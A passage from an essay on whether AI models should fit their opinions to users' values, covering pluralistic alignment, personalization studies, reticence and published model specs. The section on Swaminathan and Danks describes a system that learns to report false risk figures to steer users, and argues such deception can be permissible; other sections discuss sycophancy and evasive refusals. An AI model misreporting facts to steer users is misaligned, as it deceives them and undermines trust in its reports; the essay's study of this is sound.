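Much of the technical work on these questions uses terms from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues' *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They object to fitting a model to the "average" human preference because doing so treats disagreement between people as noise. They define three ways a model could be pluralistic, each of which would give the nurse and the retiree something different.

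An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the political term "Overton window", the set of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, the model should output

$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

where an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Both sides on assisted dying easily pass. The nurse and the retiree would read the same survey of views, so this kind of pluralism involves no tailoring.

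A *steerably pluralistic* model takes an attribute, such as a philosophy, a culture or a value, along with the prompt, and gives a reply that faithfully reflects that attribute. For example, its reply opposes assisted dying when the attribute is Catholic teaching and probably supports it when the attribute is secular liberalism.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Asked whether it is morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, a model matched to American Catholics would say yes about 40% of the time, going by the Pew survey. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it would be an absurd way to advise people, since the nurse would get an answer picked at random.

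Only the steerable model can fit its opinion to the user, and its definition leaves open who chooses the attribute. The nurse could pick it openly, or the assistant could guess it from her request for a care home with a chapel. Even if the attribute is "Catholic", it's unclear what a faithful reply would be, because the Church's doctrine gives one answer and American Catholics give two. Sorensen and colleagues note that a moral framework may allow only one faithful answer where a population allows several, and warn that broad attributes can stereotype the people they are meant to represent.

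Each kind of pluralism has other problems. A badly drawn Overton window gives fringe views false balance. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer to many attributes "within an acceptable range", but someone has to set that range and decide which attributes to forbid. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones in proportion to how common they are.

Kirk and colleagues narrow the attribute down to one person. A language model ordinarily predicts each word *w* from the words before it. In what they call *personalised alignment*, it also takes account of the user *U*:

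$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t},\, U_i)$$

A model could meet this definition by giving the nurse shorter sentences, so the formula doesn't distinguish tailoring from harmless personalization. But their list of benefits includes adapting to users' ethical beliefs and ideologies. They list confirmation bias, profiling and polarization among the matching risks, and stress that benefits and risks often come together, since an especially useful assistant may also make its user dependent on it.

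*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) questions whether representing diverse values is enough. It argues that AI systems also impose an *ontology*, a scheme of what exists and what counts as a harm, a benefit or evidence. Mushkani calls the result "ontological flattening", in which a system turns a contested, historically specific meaning into a technical category that people then treat as neutral. For example, the nurse sees home care for her mother as a duty. If the assistant records this as "prefers home care", next to "prefers short answers", it has misunderstood her, even if it recommends what she wanted.

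### Do people like fitted replies better?

Defenders of personalization also say that it works. In Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize*, the computer scientist Aldo Pacchiano says that current models optimize for what most people like but are "not actually learning what you like". Pacchiano and co-authors propose a method that has a user compare a handful of replies, estimates how much the user cares about traits such as humour, brevity and formality, and uses that profile to guide later replies. The university says this needs neither extensive retraining nor massive datasets.

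Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tests a method for inferring individual tastes from people's choices between replies. The researchers first added artificial tastes to the data, so that users often disagreed about which reply was better. In one such test, a single scoring rule for everyone predicted 52% of choices, about the same as chance, while a separate rule for each user predicted 91%. The method could also recover artificial tastes added to data with real replies. But on real people's choices with no artificial tastes added, accounting for individual tastes did not reliably improve predictions. Either these people's tastes differed less than advocates of personalization assume, or the data included too little about each person to show the differences.

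Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) examines the whole process of personalization, using 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements. The models extracted unreliable facts about users and considered two to three times as many of them relevant as people did. People judged the personalized replies no better than generic ones, but model judges rated them highly. A developer relying on model judges could therefore believe that personalization was working when its users had noticed no benefit.

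Neither study is specifically about opinions. Even if personalized replies did win more votes, the extra votes might all come from matching users' formatting preferences, such as whether they like bullet points.

### What a vote for a reply shows

A vote shows that one person preferred one reply to another on one occasion. The retiree voted for the reply that praised independence, but a developer can't conclude from this that he values independence without ruling out the other things he may have liked about the reply.

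In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of a reply mattered to them, then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Features the survey never asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the surveyed attributes. People who said they valued an attribute favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but did not favour replies that scored higher on the text-based measure of it. What people say they want is therefore somewhat connected to what they reward, but it gives a developer little guidance on how to write the next reply.

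*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged an answer more harshly when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually, even when the words were identical. The penalty was about 24 points in one period of the study and 27 in another. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found that users' evaluations of a model reflect their expectations more than its performance. A user who has heard that he is talking to the company's flagship model may rate it highly partly because of what he heard.

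If the retiree consistently picks replies that take his independence seriously, across many questions and formats, his votes are still some evidence about his values. But he may also pick those replies because they agree with him, and a system that learns from his votes cannot easily separate the two reasons. Votes for personalized replies would therefore be much better evidence for fitting a reply's style to the user than for fitting its stance.

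### Which values?

The case for fitting opinions depends on the user having values to fit them to. There are at least four candidates for the retiree's values. He tells the assistant that independence comes first. His old conversations, including weeks of questions about his mother's garden and her favourite biscuits, suggest that he cares more about having her nearby than he admits. He gives the best ratings to replies that tell him to stop feeling guilty. He would also like to be a more patient son. A recommendation that fits one of these could conflict with the others.

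The retiree knows which values he has stated to the assistant and can correct them. But stated values are often vague, and people may lack insight into themselves. Inferred values can fill the gaps, and developers are gathering more data from which to infer them. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini can connect across Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Kirk and colleagues point out a moral difference, which is that stating a preference is a conscious act that involves some reflection, whereas inference gives the user a more passive role. They do not claim that personalization, especially when based on inference, leads to results that users would endorse on reflection.

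Old records can also be misleading if the user's preferences have changed. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes systems that rank a user's past records by their similarity to the current request and insert the best matches into the prompt. A letter about care homes that the retiree wrote when his mother was well could be the closest match to his question but a poor guide to his present view.

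A stored preference can also change far more than the user intended. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports tests on twenty choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With neutral memory, the models almost never named an option without explaining the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference in memory, DeepSeek did this in 95% of its answers and Gemini in 80%. Even a stored preference for short answers had the same effect in about a third of their answers. Someone who once asked for brevity may therefore get a decision instead of an explanation, and may not know why.

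People may also want an assistant to use their values for only some purposes. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues observe in *Personalization Double Binds* that people from different cultural backgrounds may want a chatbot to reflect their food preferences and values, but not to recommend them different jobs because of their background. The nurse could reasonably want her faith to count when she asks about her mother but not when she asks about a promotion. A single profile of her values would not show the assistant which questions to apply them to.

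Translating a user's values into instructions also risks making the assistant sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, includes grading rubrics for replies that suppress a particular value. The rubric for suppressing scepticism rewards replies that build on the user's premises and penalizes those that challenge a claim without clear cause. The one for suppressing realistic expectations rewards enthusiasm about the user's goals. If a developer fitted replies in this way to people who care little for scepticism, the replies would match their values but be sycophantic.

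Aspirational values, which Lang favours, offer some protection against this. The retiree who wants to become more patient has given his adviser a reason to disagree with him when he is impatient. But aspirations may be vague, romantic or contradictory, and they change.

### The Anchoring Problem

Suppose the nurse has told her assistant for a year that children owe their parents care at home. She has also said that she wants to live up to this better than she does. Then, after three months of broken nights, she writes that she never really believed it and asks for a list of care homes.

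Lang calls the adviser's difficulty the *Anchoring Problem*. The adviser can "drop anchor" by holding a woman to the values she arrived with, but it may then lecture her when she has sincerely changed her mind. It can instead "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values or aspirations she now expresses, but it may then help her abandon something she will still care about next week.

In Lang's design, the adviser keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. When the user rejects its picture of her, there are three possible explanations, and the nurse's message would fit any of them. The adviser may have misunderstood her all along, she may have changed, or she may be suffering from *akrasia* (acting against one's own better judgement) and disowning a value because it has become hard to live by.

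To tell them apart, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who holds that an akratic person, someone who acts against her better judgment, is divided between two ways of valuing. She has endorsed one on reflection, but acts on a reason that comes from the other. Lang would have the adviser support the endorsed outlook by default. Sometimes, though, the impulse a person hasn't yet endorsed is the better one, or the start of a new commitment. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong but helps him anyway, and an assistant that held Huck to his considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

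Lang's remedy is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user work out together what has changed. The assistant might ask the nurse whether she used to believe in the duty, what she felt when it last suggested paid help, and whether she has come through similar strain before. She can ask it to explain its doubts in return. The more abrupt and unexplained the change, the more explanation the assistant may ask for. She has to defend only the claim that her new values are hers, not the values themselves. If the answer stays unclear, the assistant keeps its earlier picture of her and waits for more evidence.

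This is a sensible way for a friend to behave, and it avoids both flattery and stubbornness, but it is less obvious that a commercial product should do it. A tired woman who wants a list of care homes may not want to explain herself to software first. Lang says that the assistant must not veto or coerce her, which suggests that it should give her the list at once and ask its questions afterwards, if she wants them. The assistant would also need to be competent across the whole of philosophy and reliably tell whether a user is exhausted or has changed her mind. Lang gives philosophical arguments for the design but reports no trial of it.

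Lang also discusses an objection from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who argues that a personalized model tries to predict what the person has to decide. If the nurse's values give no answer until she chooses, the model has nothing to predict. Lang agrees that this criticism would apply to an adviser that dictated her aspirations, but replies that co-reasoning leaves the decision with her. The reply works as long as she treats the assistant as someone to argue with. Lang admits that isolated or impressionable people may accept what a machine tells them about themselves, which may then come true because they believed it. For users who haven't said how much influence they want, the default should be a cautious adviser that avoids emotional pressure.

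Lang's adviser is also designed to tell users only what they would say to themselves if they were more like the people they want to be, never what is right or wrong as such. This is close to a conditional opinion, so the most careful defence of personalized advice does not support giving users different verdicts to fit their values. Asked whether assisted dying should be legal, the adviser could help the nurse see what her commitments imply, but it could not tell her that the law should stay as it is and tell the retiree that it should change.

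### Values that an assistant should not serve

If an assistant bases its advice on the user's values, it will give cruel advice to a cruel user. Lang considers an aspiring eugenicist who sincerely believes in coercive sterilization. A developer could accept such cases for the sake of a useful technology, or exclude values far outside ordinary moral debate. Lang prefers to reply that co-reasoning forces people to examine their values, and that bad values tend to survive examination less well. That remains a hope, because some fanatics are very good at examining their beliefs.

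Kirk and colleagues propose limiting personalization in three tiers, where no lower tier may override a higher one. In the first, the law forbids personalizing a model towards such things as inciting genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits on what is legal but harmful or contested, so one might allow far-left and far-right models while another allows only centrist ones. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

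The argument about standing back also applies to the company, which still exercises moral authority over its users if it can decide which political outlooks its assistant will adopt. Defenders can fairly answer that setting the outer limits of a conversation is a smaller power than choosing its conclusion, just as a pub owner who bars people for fighting isn't telling the other customers how to vote. But this answer holds only if the limits are wide, and wider limits mean the assistant will more often help people act on values that harm someone else.

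### The doctor who likes surgery

Swaminathan and Danks (2024) argue in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* that giving each person their own system creates a new problem whenever there is an outside measure of success. In their example, a program is meant to help a doctor diagnose patients accurately, but the doctor also wants to perform interesting operations and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are.

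Suppose a patient's illness has a true severity of *s*, and the doctor always adds *b* to the figure the program gives her. If the developers reward the program when the final diagnosis is right, its best policy is to report

$$m = s - b$$

because the doctor will then arrive at (*s* − *b*) + *b* = *s*. The diagnosis is correct, and the program has achieved it by telling her something false. Nobody had to program it to deceive. It learned to *compensate* for her, as people sometimes do for a colleague they expect to let the team down.

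The same thing could happen with the care home if a developer rewarded an assistant when old people avoided falls, and let it adapt to each user. The nurse discounts the dangers of living at home, so the assistant would learn to exaggerate them. If her mother's real chance of another fall this year were 50%, it would tell her 70%. The retiree's mother has the same chance, but he worries too much about falls, so it would tell him 30%. Each might then make the choice the developer wanted, but based on a false number. The assistant would have personalized the facts it reports, which nobody in this debate defends.

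Swaminathan and Danks consider whether the program could learn the doctor's goal and serve that instead. They reply that such learning is partial and noisy, so it would reduce compensation without removing it. It would also be the wrong aim in this case, since the patient has an interest in not having an unnecessary operation. They do not conclude that compensation is always wrong. They regard it as permissible, even when it involves deception, if five conditions hold together:

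- there is good evidence that the user's values harm someone;
- a reasonable person in that position would consent to the compensation if they knew of it in advance;
- the outside goal matters much more than the user's and is realistically achievable;
- the system compensates no more than it has to;
- it actively limits the harm that this does.

The case of the surgeon's patient may well meet these conditions. The case of the nurse's mother meets the third only if we assume that the nurse is wrong, because she and the developer disagree about whether safety matters much more than care within the family. The conditions will seldom justify deceiving the user on contested questions of value.

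Compensation can also defeat its own purpose. The user may notice that she keeps falling short of her goals and try harder, which leads the system to compensate more. If she discovers what it is doing, she may stop trusting it and stop using it.

Defenders of fitted opinions can reply that this argument applies only to advice with measurable results. No later event will show whether an assistant gave the right verdict on assisted dying. But fitted verdicts still aren't safe, because a developer that rewards the user's satisfaction instead of results will push the assistant towards sycophancy.

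An assistant that gives every user the same opinion could also learn to compensate for users' mistakes. If most users underestimate the danger of falls, and developers reward the assistant for preventing falls, it will learn to exaggerate the danger to everyone. Part of the problem, then, is that developers reward results without also requiring truthful reports. The exaggeration is easier to catch when every user gets the same figure, because a doctor needs to check it only once.

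The most promising reply lets the assistant disagree openly. It can give the nurse and the retiree the same 50%, tell each which choice seems to fit their own values, and add that the mother may see things differently. If it thinks the nurse gives too little weight to the risk of a fall, it can say so and let her respond.

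## The case for withholding opinions by default

If an assistant can give the nurse and the retiree the same estimate of a fall and leave the decision to them, it could treat the law on assisted dying similarly. It would give every user the same explanation of the Commons vote, the trouble with six-month forecasts, the state of palliative care and what each side fears most, without volunteering a verdict.

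An assistant that doesn't volunteer opinions might still give one when a user asks, or, more strictly, decline even then. The milder policy is hard to apply to a question like "Should assisted dying be legal?", which is worded as a request for a verdict, though many people who type it probably want to understand the argument. A reticent assistant assumes that they do, and waits for a follow-up such as "Yes, but what do you think?" before giving its opinion.

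### Reasons for restraint

Part of the retiree's job as a voter is to make up his own mind. If a reply opens with the considerations instead of a conclusion to agree or disagree with, he has to weigh them himself, and may notice that he cares more about one than he thought. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) gives roughly this reason when it says that the company's models should behave like "a high-integrity human assistant", who helps people make their own best decisions and doesn't steer them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That passage is about which instructions a model should obey, but the same reluctance is a reason not to give verdicts on the law.

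Many people who serve the whole public already withhold their opinions by default. A reference librarian finds books on both sides of a dispute and doesn't say which side is right. A civil servant briefs ministers of whichever party won the election. A family doctor may have firm views on assisted dying, but most patients will never hear them. Their clients include people on every side, and an unrequested opinion would make some of them wonder whether they were getting the same service as everyone else.

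The comparison with librarians and other professionals has limits. A reader loses little when a librarian withholds an opinion, because the reader can ask a friend, but some people use an assistant because they have nobody else to ask. Professionals also give firm verdicts within their own field. For example, a doctor would be negligent to present "both sides" on mixing two dangerous drugs.

Finally, reticence satisfies stance invariance without requiring anyone to choose the stance. A developer that gives everyone the same opinion has to decide whose opinion to give, and no choice on assisted dying seems acceptable to both camps. A developer that gives everyone the same explanation, including the nurse and the retiree, avoids most of that difficulty. Reticence also reduces the worry that one company's product could move 100,000 votes in one direction, as long as the explanation is balanced.

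### OpenAI's rules on taking sides

OpenAI published the eighth edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document rebuilt around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Objectivity is still the default on contested matters, but the model can take a side when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

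The condition about asking is the important part for tailoring. Every rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), which compares the August and October editions, lists them from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A hint, such as something in the user's history, can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed the February 2025 objectivity rule at the user level, and the October 2026 wording has the same effect.

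If ChatGPT follows the Spec, the letter that the retiree drafted to his MP in July will not change what he reads about assisted dying in November, and the nurse's request for a care home with a chapel will not change what she reads. Her custom instruction to "answer moral questions from a Catholic point of view" can change it, because she wrote it for that purpose.

The 2025 editions give more detail on what users may request. OpenAI wanted the model to argue for nearly any viewpoint on request, and its examples include a case for limiting buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a good leader that mentions his victims at the start. A user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get an argument for taxes. In each example the user knowingly requests an argument, so the response reveals little about the model's own opinion.

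Demands for the model's own verdict are treated differently. In one example, a user says they will be punished unless the model picks a side, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce "YES". The model should also remind people who press it that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view. If the model flipped a coin for both the nurse and the retiree, they would get opposite verdicts about half the time, but the answer wouldn't depend on who was asking. It would also be worthless as advice, so the reply is presumably meant as a joke.

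The February 2025 edition sorted questions by type. It told the model to take no stance on euthanasia and describe the relevant views, but to say clearly that slavery is wrong. The model could chat casually about anchovy ice cream and appeal to common sense, since the answer matters little. OpenAI (2025) also told the model to answer morally unambiguous questions directly. For example, it should say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and a reply about "many differing perspectives" counts as a violation.

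Developers can override this default. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can instruct them to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user of that product asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved reply is a plain no, with reasons. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know that the developer has switched off the default. The policy then fails that user badly, because the product presents an opinion as its own and hides who chose it.

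### Sycophancy, memory and context in the Model Spec

Under the rule against sycophancy in the 2025 editions, the facts in a reply to an objective question should not change with the question's phrasing, and the model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". On subjective questions, the model can state its interpretation and assumptions and should give a thoughtful rationale, acting as a "firm sounding board" instead of just giving praise.

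Read strictly, the ban on changing stance applies only to objective questions, but one of OpenAI's examples partly extends it to politics. A user asks whether the model likes the current or the former president better. OpenAI forbids both "I like whichever president you like!" and a simple preference for the current president, which rules out tailoring the opinion to the user as well as giving every user the same one. The approved reply is that the model has no personal political beliefs, tries not to pick sides, and will gladly discuss both presidents' policies.

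OpenAI also became stricter about white lies. In February 2025 its guidelines still allowed those "necessary for being a good conversational partner", but by October they no longer did. Under both versions, the assistant should not say "I'm sure she'll forgive you" to a user who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks if she will forgive him.

The 2026 edition adds a section on memory, called "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its first principle, that the model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". The other rules follow from the ways that old information can mislead:

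- A request made once, in one situation, is not a standing preference unless the user says so.
- The model has to keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred.
- Preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.
- Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and the model must explain fully and accurately how it used context if they ask.

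These rules suit recommendations as well as verdicts. If a retiree asked for short answers in March, the assistant should not treat that as a request for decisions without reasons in November. *Remembered as Brief* found this mistake in tests. The last rule would also let him ask whether his July letter affected the reply. The model's answer may not be accurate, though, since OpenAI itself warns that ChatGPT's list of sources may not show every factor.

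One example in the new edition resembles the nurse who disowns her belief in home care after three bad months. A user who previously asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts it as a violation either to place the order, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, which gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the underlying principle, which is that GPT can raise considerations the user might care about on reflection but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

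OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the Spec describes how OpenAI intends them to behave. Models can fall far short of such intentions. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own written rules, found that they don't always follow them. It also cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 despite a published rule against flattery.

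### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a similar default, but relies more on character and judgement than on graded rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest edition has widened this contrast. On political and moral disputes, the constitution compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people across deep divides. Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should be able to make it in terms that the position's supporters would accept.

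Anthropic wants Claude to withhold its opinions by default only on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even to people who won't like it. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of the defaults, for example by having it argue only one side in an app for debate practice.

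The honesty rules limit how Claude may withhold its opinions. The constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", or deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. It also distinguishes sincere assertions from performances, so Claude can write a persuasive essay without lying and explain what a Catholic doctrine implies without endorsing it. If a user asks directly what Claude thinks, Claude may politely decline to say, but it can acknowledge that it has a view.

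This differs from the presidents example, in which OpenAI's model says it has no political beliefs. If testers found that the model reliably leaned one way, saying "I don't have personal political beliefs" would mislead users, while "I'd rather not say" would still be honest.

The other relevant provision is that Claude's underlying values and personality should stay the same across conversations, even under role-play or persistent pressure. Its tone can still change, as an actor plays different parts, so it may be playful in one conversation and exact in another. Combined with reticence, this gives stronger stance invariance than reticence alone. Claude may decline to tell either user its view on assisted dying, but any view it has should be the same with both.

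### When the government is the buyer

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when answering factual questions, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such a dogma.

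The order applies to what the government buys, not to what the public uses. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A nurse in a federal hospital could ask for a Catholic view and get one. The hidden instruction about affirmative action, which OpenAI lets developers give, would be much harder to reconcile with the order. It is less clear whether a user who only mentions her identity has "prompted" a judgment. If the nurse mentions her religion and the model leans towards "no", a vendor might say that she prompted it. On a sensible reading she didn't, because she never asked for a Catholic answer.

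The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies must put both principles into contracts and ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and for a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The order allows vendors to show compliance by disclosing information such as system prompts, specifications and test results, and aims to keep agencies from demanding the model's weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor hasn't complied or fixed the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system.

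The order's procedure is workable, but its definition of neutrality is weak. It doesn't say how to tell a neutral answer from a slanted one, and its only example of dogma comes from one side of American politics. An administration of the other party could change only that example and expect different answers. Defenders can argue that requiring disclosure is useful whichever party is in power. That seems right, though disclosure reveals a slant without removing it.

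### Neutrality in numbers

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a definition that people could test. The neutral answer to a contested question is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. If *a_g*(*y*) is the share of group *g* that approves of answer *y*, one way to write this is

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\; \min_{g}\; a_g(y)$$

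For each possible answer, find the group that likes it least, and then choose the answer for which that group's approval is highest. Suppose a developer shows five replies about assisted dying to supporters and opponents of a change in the law, with these invented results:

| Reply | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, with strict safeguards" | 92% | 12% | 12% |
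| "No" | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Both cases, with autonomy first and at greater length | 90% | 56% | 56% |
| Both cases at equal length, each in terms its own side accepts | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| "I can't discuss this" | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The fourth reply is best. A developer that looked only at average approval would choose the third, which scores 73% to the fourth's 70.5% because supporters like it so much. The third reply contains no verdict, so it would pass a crude test for neutrality, but opponents can tell that it isn't quite fair to them. Equal approval from both camps isn't enough by itself either, since they dislike the refusal equally.

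The formula protects minorities because the size of a camp doesn't affect the result, but the choice of camps affects it a great deal. Suppose the developer adds disabled campaigners who worry about pressure to die, and only 45% of them approve of the fourth reply because it gives their concern one line. A sixth reply that treats the concern properly is approved by 66% of supporters, 68% of opponents and 67% of the campaigners, so it now wins with a lowest figure of 66%. The formula doesn't determine whether the campaigners, or a tiny sect, should count as a separate camp.

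Approval also does not guarantee truth. Both camps might approve of a false statement that neither campaign had exaggerated anything. The definition therefore needs to require accuracy first, so that developers compare only true answers. It would then be a much better target than "no opinions". But advocates of reticence may not expect that, under this definition, a verdict would be the neutral answer if it won more approval from every side than a balanced survey did.

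### An explanation can lean too

An assistant that never recommends anything can still favour one side through emphasis, as the Princeton audit found in ChatGPT's answers about the midterms. OpenAI has tried to write rules against this. In one example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply is a cheerful yes. The forbidden reply never says no, but it dwells on the nation's failings and suggests ways to honour marginalized communities, which OpenAI says implies there is a correct way to celebrate. In another example, a user asks for a description of a jirga, an Afghan tribal council. The approved reply explains the council's local standing and reports that some rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds. The forbidden reply calls it an institution that modern courts should probably replace. A ban on explicit verdicts would catch that reply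 but miss the forbidden one about Independence Day.

Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no set of rules could remove slant completely. Their reasons are that people disagree about what neutrality is, and that bias enters through the training data, the design of the algorithms and the way users interact with the system. They also doubt that complete neutrality would always be desirable. But they draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and conclude that developers should approximate it. They describe eight techniques for doing this, which apply to a single output, a whole system, or the market of systems that people can choose from. These include refusing to answer, setting out several reasonable views, being open about a slant, and keeping a variety of models available.

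The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible refutes anyone who promises it, but it is a much weaker objection to withholding opinions by default. Imperfect neutrality is still useful. An explanation with a mild slant gives the opposing case some room and lets readers reach their own conclusions. Adding a verdict would keep the slant and also tell readers what the assistant concluded.

Anthropic raised a more awkward problem in 2024, when it warned that a model trained to deny having opinions would seem more objective than it is. The retiree knows he is reading one side when the assistant writes "I think the law should change", but he may take a survey for the plain facts even if it puts the dying person's autonomy first and buries the worry about coercion. A hidden bias can therefore do more harm than an admitted one. Even if the assistant gives no verdict, its developer should still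 hold its explanations to Stray's standard, by showing them to people on each side before release, and have the assistant admit that its selection may be imperfect.

### Which questions are contested?

If an assistant withholds its opinions on contested questions, someone must decide which questions are contested. If a developer wrongly treats a settled question as open, its assistant treats nonsensical or cruel views as worthy of respect. The opposite mistake leads the assistant to present one answer to an open question as correct to every user, while the company still describes it as neutral.

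Assisted dying is easy to classify as contested after a vote of 286 to 270. OpenAI's published examples are mostly easy too, and Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new ones, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. More guidance from outside the companies would help, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little exists, although developers around the world have begun to publish model specs.

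Eating meat is harder to classify. Most people do it without qualms, so it might look uncontroversial in an opinion poll, but many people who have studied the arguments think it is seriously wrong. A developer that relies on polls to measure disagreement will miss moral questions that most people haven't considered yet, but deferring to philosophers would replace the public's judgement with theirs.

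In the United States in 1850, an assistant that withheld its opinion whenever the public was divided would have presented both sides of slavery. The February 2025 Spec called for a clear answer on slavery, which shows that it rightly relied on a moral judgement rather than a neutral procedure. But this means that reticence depends on a moral view about what is beyond dispute, and its defenders should admit this and publish the list.

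Withholding a verdict may also favour whatever law is in force. OpenAI makes a similar point against avoiding topics altogether, saying that "Refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda". A campaigner for assisted dying could extend this to say that an assistant with no opinion leaves the ban in place. The extension is weak because refusing to discuss the subject deprives reformers of arguments, while a good explanation gives them their best ones, along with the best replies. If the ban survives that discussion, the assistant's lack of an opinion isn't the reason.

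### People who want an answer

Suppose the nurse has read and understood both cases and writes, "I know the arguments. What do *you* think?" A third survey of the debate would be insulting, and people would soon stop asking a friend who kept answering "there are many perspectives." Respect for her judgement was supposed to be a reason to withhold an opinion, but now it seems to be a reason to give one, since she can hear a view and reject it.

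Defenders of the stricter policy have to argue that an assistant that talks to millions may owe the public a restraint that a friend doesn't. That justifies declining to give an opinion on the law, but not being evasive about it. Anthropic's approach, in which the assistant openly declines while admitting it has a view, treats the user better than flipping a coin or claiming to have no beliefs. Defenders of the milder policy would let the assistant answer briefly, including its doubts, once she has plainly asked. The assistant would then have to give the retiree the same answer, and the developer would again need to explain where the opinion came from.

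A list of options and costs can badly fail someone facing a private question like the care home. The retiree may have already spent weeks on lists. He is tired, his mother has fallen twice, and he wants someone competent to say which choice looks better and why. People who can afford a care consultant will get a recommendation, so an assistant that withholds its opinion mostly lets down those who can't afford one.

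Neither company's rules demand that. Anthropic's reticence is mainly about hot-button issues, and a decision about one man's mother isn't one. In the 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI wants GPT to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act, and 日本時事新聞 reports a warning against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The Spec also tells GPT to set out important trade-offs briefly when several approaches are reasonable and the user would probably want to compare them. An assistant that follows these rules can tell the retiree that daily carers look like the better next step, name the fact that would change its mind, and ask what his mother wants.

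## The case for letting users choose the viewpoint openly

A developer can let users choose the viewpoint the assistant answers from. It then doesn't have to choose one opinion on assisted dying for everybody, or give the nurse a third survey of the debate when she has asked for a verdict. On this position, the assistant may tell the nurse no and the retiree yes, but only if each has knowingly asked for the viewpoint behind the answer. The assistant may not treat her religion or his July letter to his MP as such a request.

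Newspaper readers already choose a viewpoint openly. A woman who buys a Catholic weekly expects it to oppose assisted dying, and she can buy a different paper next week. She would have reason to complain if a general newspaper found out which church she attends and printed a special edition for her, even if every article in it were accurate.

### Quiet personalization and explicit choice

The main defence of open choice is the Free Systems essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. Its author, Andrew Hall, is a Stanford political economist who launched Free Systems to research AI and politics (Gilson, 2026, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*). Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which has its own AI assistant.

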